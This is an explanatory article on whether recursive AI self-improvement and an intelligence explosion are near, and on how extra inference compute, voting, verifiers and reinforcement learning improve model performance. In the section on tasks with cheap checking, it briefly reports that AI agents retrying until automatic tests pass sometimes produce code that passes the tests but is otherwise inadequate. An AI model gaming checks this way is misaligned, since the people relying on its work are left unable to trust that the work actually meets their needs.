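# Is recursive self-improvement of AI imminent? Inference-time compute and the case for an intelligence explosion

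## What recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. RSI can continue for a long time without causing an intelligence explosion, though people often treat the two as one event. For example, better computer chips have long powered the tools that engineers use to design the next chips, and this is not considered an explosion. These ideas were long speculative, but they have become a practical question because AI companies now delegate much of the work of building new models to existing ones.

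### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's term

The idea dates from the 1950s, before any machine could carry it out. According to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". By 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, was describing a machine good enough to design a better one.

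In a widely quoted 1965 argument, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind.

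Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if a machine can design a better one, the better machine may not be able to make the next improvement as easily. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) criticize Good on this point in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper mostly by economists. They argue that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the self-improvement loop runs short of something else it needs.

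The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues could not determine its origin, but they credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it in writings of 2001 and 2008, and perhaps with coining it. Yudkowsky had in mind a "seed AI", a program designed from the start to improve itself. In the December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued that a process capable of improving other processes should, when turned on itself, either flatline or "FOOM", and that progress on a human scale was very unlikely.

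The economist Robin Hanson disagreed. In the exchange collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he pointed out that tools have always helped to improve other tools. Such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and by his count no more than three in human history substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He cited Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without ever becoming radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky put more weight on "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource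 for its own next round of work.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky narrowed the dispute to one quantity, the returns on cognitive reinvestment. This is roughly how much thinking ability a system gains from the thinking ability it puts into improving itself. Economists who study the subject now try to measure something close to this.

The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Recursive self-improvement* held that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves than a purpose-built seed AI. That expectation now looks dated, because today's leading systems are neural networks. They mostly write code and run experiments inside a company, which then trains a new network, rather than rewriting themselves. This raises the question of what the "self" in self-improvement is. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) takes a sceptical view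 of this question and argues that each such loop depends on an automatic signal that can stand in for human judgement about what counts as better.

### Four things that share a name

Usage of the term RSI varies widely. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) defines it as "when AI systems help train their successors". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies it to AI that helps speed up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "We are not there yet". The widest definition is in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Because the definitions differ, a headline that RSI has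 begun and a company's statement that it has not can both be true.

Cunningham and colleagues sidestep the term and define four narrower ones.

| Term | What it means in Cunningham and colleagues | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow | Whether the loop is strong enough to matter; most technologies arguably have one |
| R&D automatability | AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Whether companies replace their researchers, and whether progress speeds up |
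| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems suffice to keep AI progress speeding up, with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs | How fast progress becomes, and how long the acceleration lasts |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | Whether anything in the physical world could follow such a curve |

The term is "automatability" rather than "automation" because AI might be able to do all the research while companies still employ people to do it, due to regulation or slow adoption. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, whether progress accelerates depends on how strongly a gain in AI capability contributes to the next gain. Progress could therefore in principle accelerate with some humans still in the loop, or fail to accelerate even with full automation.

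The condition about outside inputs also matters, because AI has improved quickly for years while everything that goes into it grew. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Rapid progress alongside that growth is not evidence that AI could sustain the acceleration alone. That depends on whether progress would keep accelerating if the hiring and chip deliveries stopped.

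The literature disagrees about what "explosion" means. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, uses the word for a dramatic acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Either can happen without the other. If AI progress ran at ten times its present pace for six months and then dropped back, the world would get five years of advances in half a year, which is an explosion under the first definition but not the second. A curve that reaches infinity in the year 2300, on the other hand, could show no dramatic acceleration for decades.

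The Forethought essay on dynamics expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. Researchers who use such models generally assume that the models will stop matching reality before that point. The calendar meaning is the useful one for a question about the next few years.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops in AI development, which run through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories, and ranks them by delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months, getting a new chip design into production takes many months, and building a factory takes years. Software is also the easiest to automate, since the work happens entirely on computers. Most of the current debate is therefore about a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which progress comes only from better algorithms, data and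 code while the stock of chips stays fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues allow that a real acceleration could be "narrow", with AI getting better and better at making AI algorithms more efficient, and at similar tasks with easily checked answers, while its usefulness to the wider economy grows at an ordinary rate.

### Three cases

When a chatbot drafts an answer, looks for mistakes and rewrites it, each pass builds on the last and the answer may well improve, but the model does not. Its weights, the numbers that a company adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds, stay the same, so it will be no better at the next question. The revision becomes part of recursive self-improvement only if someone trains a later model on the corrected answers.

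A model that can edit files and run programs is an agent, and it can repair a bug in its own supporting code. The repair lasts and may help the agent find the next bug sooner, but further improvement can still stall. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion* gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, that optimises itself. It speeds itself up once and then can't improve any further. One reason for such stalls is that there may be little room for improvement. If the low-level routines that run on AI chips are at 50% of their possible efficiency, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, then perfecting them can only double it. The wiki entry on *Recursive self-improvement* distinguishes an agent that merely improves itself, which makes steady gains, from one that gets better at improving itself, which makes growing gains.

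The argument for an intelligence explosion requires a model that designs its successor. If the model does all the work alone, this meets even Anthropic's strict definition of recursive self-improvement. Even then, progress may or may not accelerate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each generation takes three months to build.

- If successive generations raise software efficiency by 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and so on, efficiency ends up at about double where it started and stays there, with every researcher automated.
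- If every generation adds 40%, efficiency almost quadruples each year. That is fast, but no faster in the tenth year than in the first.
- If the gains grow from one generation to the next, or the three months shrink while the gains hold up, progress keeps speeding up.

Capability can reach infinity by some date only if the generation time, meaning the time one trip around the loop takes, shrinks towards zero before then. If each generation takes three months, only forty fit into ten years, and forty finite gains make a finite total, however large. This is why the Forethought essay on dynamics emphasizes generation time so heavily. Growth could still be alarming without reaching infinity, since it can outpace every exponential even if the generation time doesn't shrink towards zero.

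### Three kinds of compute and two yardsticks

AI companies use computing power, or compute, in three ways that matter here. Training compute is the computation used to create a model.

Experimental compute is the computing power used to test research ideas before they go into a model, including trial runs, comparisons and failed attempts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

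Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model, and the company pays for it with every use. Some of that use is now research. An automated researcher is a running copy of an AI model that does AI research, so the size of an automated workforce depends on how much inference compute the company can spare and how much each copy needs. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of their research budgets labs spend on inference for research. Many chips can run both inference and experiments, so a lab that runs more copies may have less compute left for the experiments those copies design.

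Two measures of AI capability are common in this debate. One is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes on software tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours a year after that. These figures refer to the person's working time, though people often misread them as the time a model can work unattended. A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails about half of the 12-hour tasks.

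The research organisation Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that models from different years can be compared on the same scale. Individual benchmarks are no longer useful for comparing strong models once scores approach the maximum. On SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real bugs in real software, scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI. A ten-point gain on the index does not translate directly into an amount of research done, so that relationship has to be estimated separately.

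### The argument for an imminent explosion

With these notions in place, the case for a near-term, software-driven intelligence explosion comes down to five premises:

1. AI does a large and growing share of AI research.
2. This speeds up AI progress.
3. The gains outrun diminishing returns, so that progress keeps accelerating.
4. No other input blocks the loop.
5. All this happens within a few years.

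Good in effect assumed the endpoint of the first premise, a machine that already beats every human designer, and took the next three premises for granted. He also addressed the fifth, in a passage that Vernor Vinge later quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by judging it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but this is evidence against Good's timing more than against the mechanism.

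Chan and colleagues describe a modern version of the mechanism. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. But a larger effective workforce does not necessarily speed up progress. A lab could let AI write nearly all of its code and gain little speed if its researchers had mostly been waiting for experiments to finish.

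Research usually has diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers as the easy discoveries ran out. AI could be different because a better AI system adds to the supply of researchers, unlike a better strain of wheat. Whether it adds enough to cause an intelligence explosion is an empirical question. Chan and colleagues accept that the productivity gains so far are too small for an explosion, but think that newer systems are probably getting close.

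The fourth premise covers several obstacles. Experiments need compute, and training needs data. Some tasks may remain hard to automate long after AI can do the rest, and a few steps take a long time no matter who does them, such as training runs that can last three months or more. A hard limit on any one of these could be enough to keep the loop at a modest speed.

Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate from recent trends that months-long AI research projects will be automated by mid-2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of their co-authors, told Axios that there is a better than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about automation and don't give a date for an intelligence explosion, which also requires the middle three premises.

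The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, ends up giving the conclusion about a one in three chance. Someone who rejects the conclusion can still expect a very large change. For example, the loop could speed up AI progress threefold and then level off, which would not be an explosion in any of the senses above.

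Chan and colleagues calculate that a single leading developer has enough compute today to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems do. Inference scaling, which means using more inference compute on each task to improve performance, affects that condition because it can make each automated researcher more capable but also more expensive to run. A fixed stock of chips can then run fewer of them.

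## How extra computing at run time improves answers

A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes a roughly fixed amount of computation to produce. A model that has to answer at once therefore uses no more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. Inference scaling removes this limit by letting the model write out its reasoning first, running it many times on the same question, or letting it work for hours with tools. These methods don't change the model's weights, but how well a model uses the extra computation depends heavily on its training.

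### Longer chains of reasoning

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It helps because the model takes in everything it has written so far each time it produces a new token. Asked for 17 × 24, it can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and then add them, rather than having to reach 408 in one step. On a harder problem, it can also find a mistake several lines back or switch to another method.

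Models that have only learned to imitate ordinary text tend to be bad at recovering from their own errors. Most published text presents a finished argument without the false starts, so it contains few examples of how to do this.

Reinforcement learning gives a model practice at reasoning. A company gives the model problems whose answers can be checked, and the model writes several solutions to each. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write out ideal reasoning for the model to copy. Lecture slides from Stanford's CS224R course (2026) describe how R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote 16 solutions per question during this training. Its answers grew longer as they became more accurate.

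OpenAI's first model of this kind, o1, came out in September 2024. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) also included two charts that shaped later research, one showing that accuracy rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and the other that it rose with the time the finished model spent on each problem.

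The philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* describes two kinds of scaling: training the AI in more effective reasoning techniques and letting it think for longer. Each makes the other more valuable. A technique that takes 10,000 tokens is useless if the model is limited to 1,000, and a higher limit doesn't help a model that keeps repeating the same reasoning. Because of this interaction, it is hard to say how much recent AI progress comes from inference compute alone.

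### Voting, search and agents

A developer can run many separate attempts instead of one long one and combine the results. The simplest method is a vote, in which the most common final answer wins. Voting works when the correct attempts agree and the errors are spread across many different answers. According to the Stanford slides, it raised the model Minerva's score from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the gain levelled off before 100 attempts. For o1, a vote among 64 attempts raised the AIME score from 74% to 83%. Ranking 1,000 attempts with a separately trained scoring function raised it to 93%.

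Voting uses as much computing on hopeless attempts as on good ones. Search is meant to avoid this by scoring partial solutions, dropping the weak ones and extending the rest. Game-playing programs have long worked this way. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, reached superhuman strength by combining a trained network with a search through possible continuations during play. Search with a language model requires a way to tell promising partial solutions from bad ones. Lightman and colleagues introduced models in 2023 that score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, according to the teaching page *Test-time compute*. They used the scores to choose among finished solutions, and reached 78.2% on MATH, but the same scores can guide a search.

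Agents can gather new information from outside the model, which thinking alone can't provide. An agent working on a program writes some code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. After a few hours, the record of this work may exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once. The supporting software then replaces the older part with a summary, a step developers call compaction. How the software handles this record can greatly affect results. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 tripled its score on a set of puzzle games once the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction. With these settings, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

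*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether six models did better when a computing budget went to one long attempt or was split among several short ones. A question counted as solved if any attempt got it right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, splitting the budget ten ways raised the solve rate from 42% to 61%. On the research-level mathematics problems of FrontierMath and the software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, it added only about three percentage points, and only when the total budget was very large. Those tasks require many connected steps, and a tenth of the budget is often too little to make meaningful progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short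 attempts than with one long one, although the test had only twelve problems.

### Fifty attempts at one problem

If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. In general, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate of a single attempt.

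If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it needs 20 attempts on average to solve it. At $1 per attempt, a right answer costs about $20, provided that someone can recognise it. METR's *Metrics of Agent Ability* (2026) calls this figure, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, the "cost-of-pass". It is a simple way to compare a cheap, unreliable model with an expensive, reliable one.

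The 92% is only the chance that a right answer is somewhere in the pile. The chance of ending up with it depends on how someone picks it out:

| How someone picks one answer from the 50 | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| At random | 5% |
| By vote, when one particular mistake turns up in 20% of attempts | about 1% |
| With a checker that accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones | about 34% |
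| With a checker that accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones | about 80% |
| With a perfect checker | about 92% |

Voting does worse than picking an attempt at random here, because the right answer turns up two or three times and the most common wrong answer about ten times. More attempts make that wrong answer more certain to win the vote. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) lists this among the known weaknesses of voting, along with its limited use for tasks that have no short, exact answer to count. Fifty research plans, for example, will all be different, so there is no most common plan to choose.

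More attempts don't make up for the weaker checker either. It accepts almost two wrong answers for every right one, whether the model makes 50 attempts or 50,000. Improving the checker raises the success rate far more than adding attempts does.

Experiments have found the same gap between generating a correct answer and identifying it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, up to 10,000 times on each MATH problem. With 100 attempts, at least one answer was right on 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 this rose to 98.44%. But when the researchers used voting or a trained scoring model to choose one answer, the largest increase in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

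OpenAI had a similar experience with a programming version of o1. The 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points when OpenAI's software chose which of its many candidate programs to submit, and would have averaged 156 if the choice had been random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, without any selection by OpenAI's software, since the contest's grader was checking the programs instead.

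### Tasks with and without cheap checking

Extra inference compute is therefore most useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Code often qualifies because anyone can run it, and so does a mathematical proof written in a language that a computer can verify. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem can be very useful when a computer can check its proofs. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models settled the Erdős unit-distance problem, a long-standing question in geometry. OpenAI reported the result as a probability of success that varied with the amount of compute used.

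McFadyen and colleagues measured how much feedback helps by letting models submit answers repeatedly. In one version, the models learned after each submission whether it was right, while in the other they learned only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. The 9.3-point figure overstates the gain because it counts a question as solved if any submission was right, even if the model later changed its answer. The 25.2-point gain depends on an answer key, which nobody has for an open question.

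There is a similar divide in real work. METR's progress report of June 2026 found that agents at AI companies could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgement.

AI research includes some tasks whose results are easy to check and others whose results are not. If an agent rewrites a training program to run faster, timing it and running a few tests will show whether it succeeded. Finding out whether a new training method still works in a much larger model takes an expensive experiment, and it may take years to learn whether a research question was worth asking. More inference compute should help a lot with speeding up programs and much less with choosing research questions. Salvaggio's objection that self-improvement loops depend on an automatic signal is strongest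 for tasks like choosing questions.

Even in software, automatic tests are an incomplete check. An entry from March 2026 in METR's *Notes* reports that the people who maintain software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests of a common benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Tests may show that a bug is gone, but not that the new code is readable or fits the rest of the project. An agent that keeps trying until the tests pass will sometimes find a solution that passes them but is otherwise inadequate.

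Developers can use other AI models as judges where no automatic test exists. This helps if the judges make different mistakes, but judges that make the same mistake will agree on the wrong answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns against assuming that a majority vote of judges converges to the truth. It also advises developers to remeasure a checker's error rate whenever they change the model that produces the answers, at least where safety depends on the checker.

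### What the next point costs

On many benchmarks, each tenfold increase in inference compute adds about the same number of points. Imagine a model that scores 40% with $1 of compute per task, 50% with $10, 60% with $100 and 70% with $1,000. The first ten-point gain costs an extra $9 per task, and the last costs an extra $900.

On a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each step multiplies the cost by ten, the four scores lie on a straight line and can look like steady progress. On an ordinary axis, the curve would rise steeply at first and then look almost flat. Ord made this point in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay for Forethought. OpenAI's o1 chart had a logarithmic axis with no numbers on it. Ord noted that the results in *Large Language Monkeys*, where the model uses brute force by simply trying over and over, form a similar line. A straight line on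 such a chart therefore can't show that a model is doing anything cleverer than brute force, though Ord guessed that o1 was.

Ord's main example was o3, the successor to o1, on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. The most expensive version of o3 scored 88%, but it used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1 in the same comparison. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for about $3. By April 2025, the published cost estimate for a cheaper version of o3 had risen tenfold, and Ord (2025) presumed that the expensive version had actually cost about $30,000 per puzzle.

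Ord also argued that making a model a few times cheaper at every score, which moves the whole curve to the left, is useful but modest progress when costs grow exponentially. A steeper curve, or one that levels off at a higher score, would be more impressive.

McFadyen and colleagues compared three generations of models from each of two companies, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The later models mainly improved by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, but they didn't consistently use fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the token budget grew, while later ones generally kept improving. AISI reported in March 2026 that, in cybersecurity tests, recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed.

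AISI's *More compute, more capability*, also from 2026, gives the clearest recent curve. It uses a stricter version of the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million per task lifted this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Twenty times the compute made the horizon about seven times as long. An earlier model's horizon grew by a similar multiple over the same range, about six times, from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

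A sevenfold gain for a twentyfold increase in budget is a much better return than Ord's charts suggest, partly because the charts measure different things. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time the task would take a skilled person. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a benchmark contains about equal numbers of six-minute, one-hour and ten-hour tasks, each tenfold increase in budget brings another equal share of them within reach. The percentage score then rises by only the same amount each time, even though the tokens needed for a task grow in proportion to its length.

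It is often useful to compare an agent's cost with that of a person doing the same job. In its survey of metrics, METR judges that on most tasks today, agents do better than people on small budgets, but people get more out of large ones. METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) proposes measuring the budget above which hiring a human is more cost-effective. For AI research, that budget has to include the cost of running experiments as well as the tokens.

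### Where extra compute stops helping

Errors have more chances to build up in long tasks. If each step of a 100-step job has a 99% chance of going right and no mistake can be repaired, the job succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. This calculation underestimates the success rate of an agent that can test its work, because the agent can catch many mistakes and go back to fix them. The damage comes from errors that no test reveals, such as a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that their results drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

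Models also often stop producing new answers before they reach their token limit. When McFadyen and colleagues tested models without feedback, at least 92% of runs on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions graded against criteria written by doctors, raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added just 0.3 points. Models often wrote a good answer on this benchmark and then made it worse by revising it. The researchers caution that a different set-up might produce better results from the same models.

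Models are also weak on visual questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and closely related questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text. A likely explanation is that a model that has misread the picture then reasons carefully from a false premise.

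Looking at an image again doesn't reliably correct a model's mistakes in reading it. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of scientific images, models could zoom in on an image and run code to measure it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost the same, 60% and 59%, although Claude used these tools 3.6 times as often. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, eight models tried each of 2,876 questions three times, and 16% of the questions went unsolved in every attempt. Repeated attempts help only if each has some chance of success, and on questions like these that chance may be close to zero.

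Voting among different models may not correct their visual mistakes, because they tend to make the same ones. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures from 24 models by cause and attributed only 5% of them to abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for exactly the same reason.

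## Is inference compute becoming more important?

People who say that inference compute is becoming more important may mean that it explains a growing share of the gains in AI capability, that it takes up a growing share of AI companies' computing budgets, or that it is now the main route to further gains. These claims need separate evidence because one could be true without the others. For example, a company could use most of its chips to serve customers while its progress came from better training methods.

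### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

In his October 2025 essay *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to measure how much of the improvement in early reasoning models came from reinforcement learning and how much from the longer reasoning it made possible. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the model Anthropic probably built it from, an October 2024 release nicknamed Sonnet 3.6.

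Epoch AI recorded Sonnet 3.7's scores at several lengths of reasoning. Ord drew a line through these scores to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would score if it wrote no more than Sonnet 3.6 did. The difference between this estimate and Sonnet 3.6's actual score is the gain from reinforcement learning at equal length. The rest of the improvement, up to Sonnet 3.7's best score, is the gain from longer reasoning.

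| Benchmark | Gain from reinforcement learning at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (the hardest problems in the MATH set) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for the AIME exam) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

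The longer reasoning used much more compute. Sonnet 3.7 wrote up to 30 times as much text on the MATH problems and more than ten times as much on GPQA Diamond.

Ord had to assume that Sonnet 3.6 was the starting point for Sonnet 3.7. Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 fit this assumption. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two models have almost the same pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. The 92% in the table is less certain, since it relies on a straight-line trend, which can't continue indefinitely because scores are capped at 100%. Ord also tried curves that level off and still found that longer reasoning accounted for most of the gain.

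A more basic problem is that the split between reinforcement learning and longer reasoning depends on which is counted first. Ord counted reinforcement learning first. Suppose 30 times as many tokens would have raised Sonnet 3.6's score on the MATH problems by only 5 points, because it hadn't been trained to use them well. Counting longer reasoning first would then attribute 5 of the 34 points to it and the other 29 to reinforcement learning. Both orders are valid, so Ord's 82% is best read as the share of the improvement that a user would lose by limiting Sonnet 3.7 to the number of tokens Sonnet 3.6 used.

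Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier tested Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking mode off and estimated that training and inference compute each accounted for about half of the gain. Ord replied that even with thinking off, the model wrote about twice as much as Sonnet 3.6, so some of the gain that Ho and Berg credited to training came from extra tokens.

### The exchange rate between training and thinking

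In his next essay, Ord used charts OpenAI had published for o1 and o3 to estimate how much reinforcement learning it takes to match a given increase in inference. On the AIME exam, 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. In a later chart covering both o1 and o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

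As a rule of thumb, multiplying inference compute by k gives about the same gain as multiplying reinforcement learning compute by k². Tripling inference compute therefore helps about as much as a roughly tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

A company pays for training once but for inference on every use, so scaling up reinforcement learning can cost less than scaling up inference, even when it takes a larger increase in compute. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning grows tenfold, from 1% of the cost of pretraining to 10%, which raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. Getting the same improvement from inference would triple the cost of every answer.

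OpenAI's later models fit the rule reasonably well. On OpenAI's charts, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. Ord inferred that GPT-5 had received about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but OpenAI had not published the amount. Other changes to the models could also explain part of the improvement.

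In these comparisons, each new model did better than the last at the same length of reasoning, which counts against the idea that inference explains a growing share of progress. Pretraining has also picked up again since Ord described it as stalled. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, and this loss doesn't depend on how long a model later reasons.

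### Longer tasks or more effort on each task

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a February 2026 post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that AI agents aren't less efficient just because they cost more to run on larger tasks. A person also costs more for ten hours of work than for ten minutes. The post proposes measuring an AI system's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task.

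If a new model can do tasks twice as long as its predecessor could, at twice the cost, its cost as a fraction of the human cost hasn't changed. Developers could repeat this kind of gain many times without AI becoming more expensive than human labour. But if a model manages longer tasks because its users now pay 30% of the human cost rather than 3%, there is little room to do the same again. Ord's concern about inference scaling applies only to this second case.

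Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was repeatable, with some exceptions. For example, the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably depended on using much more inference compute relative to human cost. But Redwood's post used invented data to illustrate its argument, so it did not settle the question.

In METR's time-horizon tests, when current models succeed at tasks near their own time horizon, the tokens they use cost roughly 3% of what a person would charge. That percentage has not trended upward across successive models, while their horizons have grown from minutes to hours. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, almost as fast as without the cap.

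The 3% figure probably makes AI look cheaper than it would be in ordinary use. It leaves out failed attempts, and the long tasks that a model finishes may be the ones that need few tokens. The trend is more informative than the figure itself, because these problems could hide a rising cost only if they got worse from one model to the next.

Ord used METR's data to argue that the hourly cost of leading AI agents was rising exponentially, but Ord's critics have the better evidence on this question. Ord took the budget at which a model's time horizon stops growing and divided it by the horizon. This overstates the cost, because the budget has to cover tasks much longer than the horizon. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method, reaching a horizon in that range takes a budget of more than $10. The calculation also priced o3 and GPT-5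 using cost data from o1, which was particularly expensive.

Longer reasoning therefore explains much of the jump from the chatbots of 2024 to the first reasoning models. There is only a weak case that longer reasoning has accounted for a growing share of progress since then.

### Why prices fall while bills rise

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly. Epoch AI's price data from 2025 show annual declines of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and the score. Those are prices per token, which can overstate the decline when newer models use many more tokens to answer the same question. Estimates based on the total cost of running a benchmark put the decline at about 5- to 10-fold a year.

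Part of this decline comes from cheaper hardware and from competition between sellers. Looking only at open-weight models reduces the effect of competition, because anyone with enough chips can run them, which leaves sellers little room for large profit margins. After the fall in hardware prices is also removed, the remaining decline is about threefold a year. This figure estimates how fast better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data, reduce the computation needed for a fixed task. Such savings also determine how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can run.

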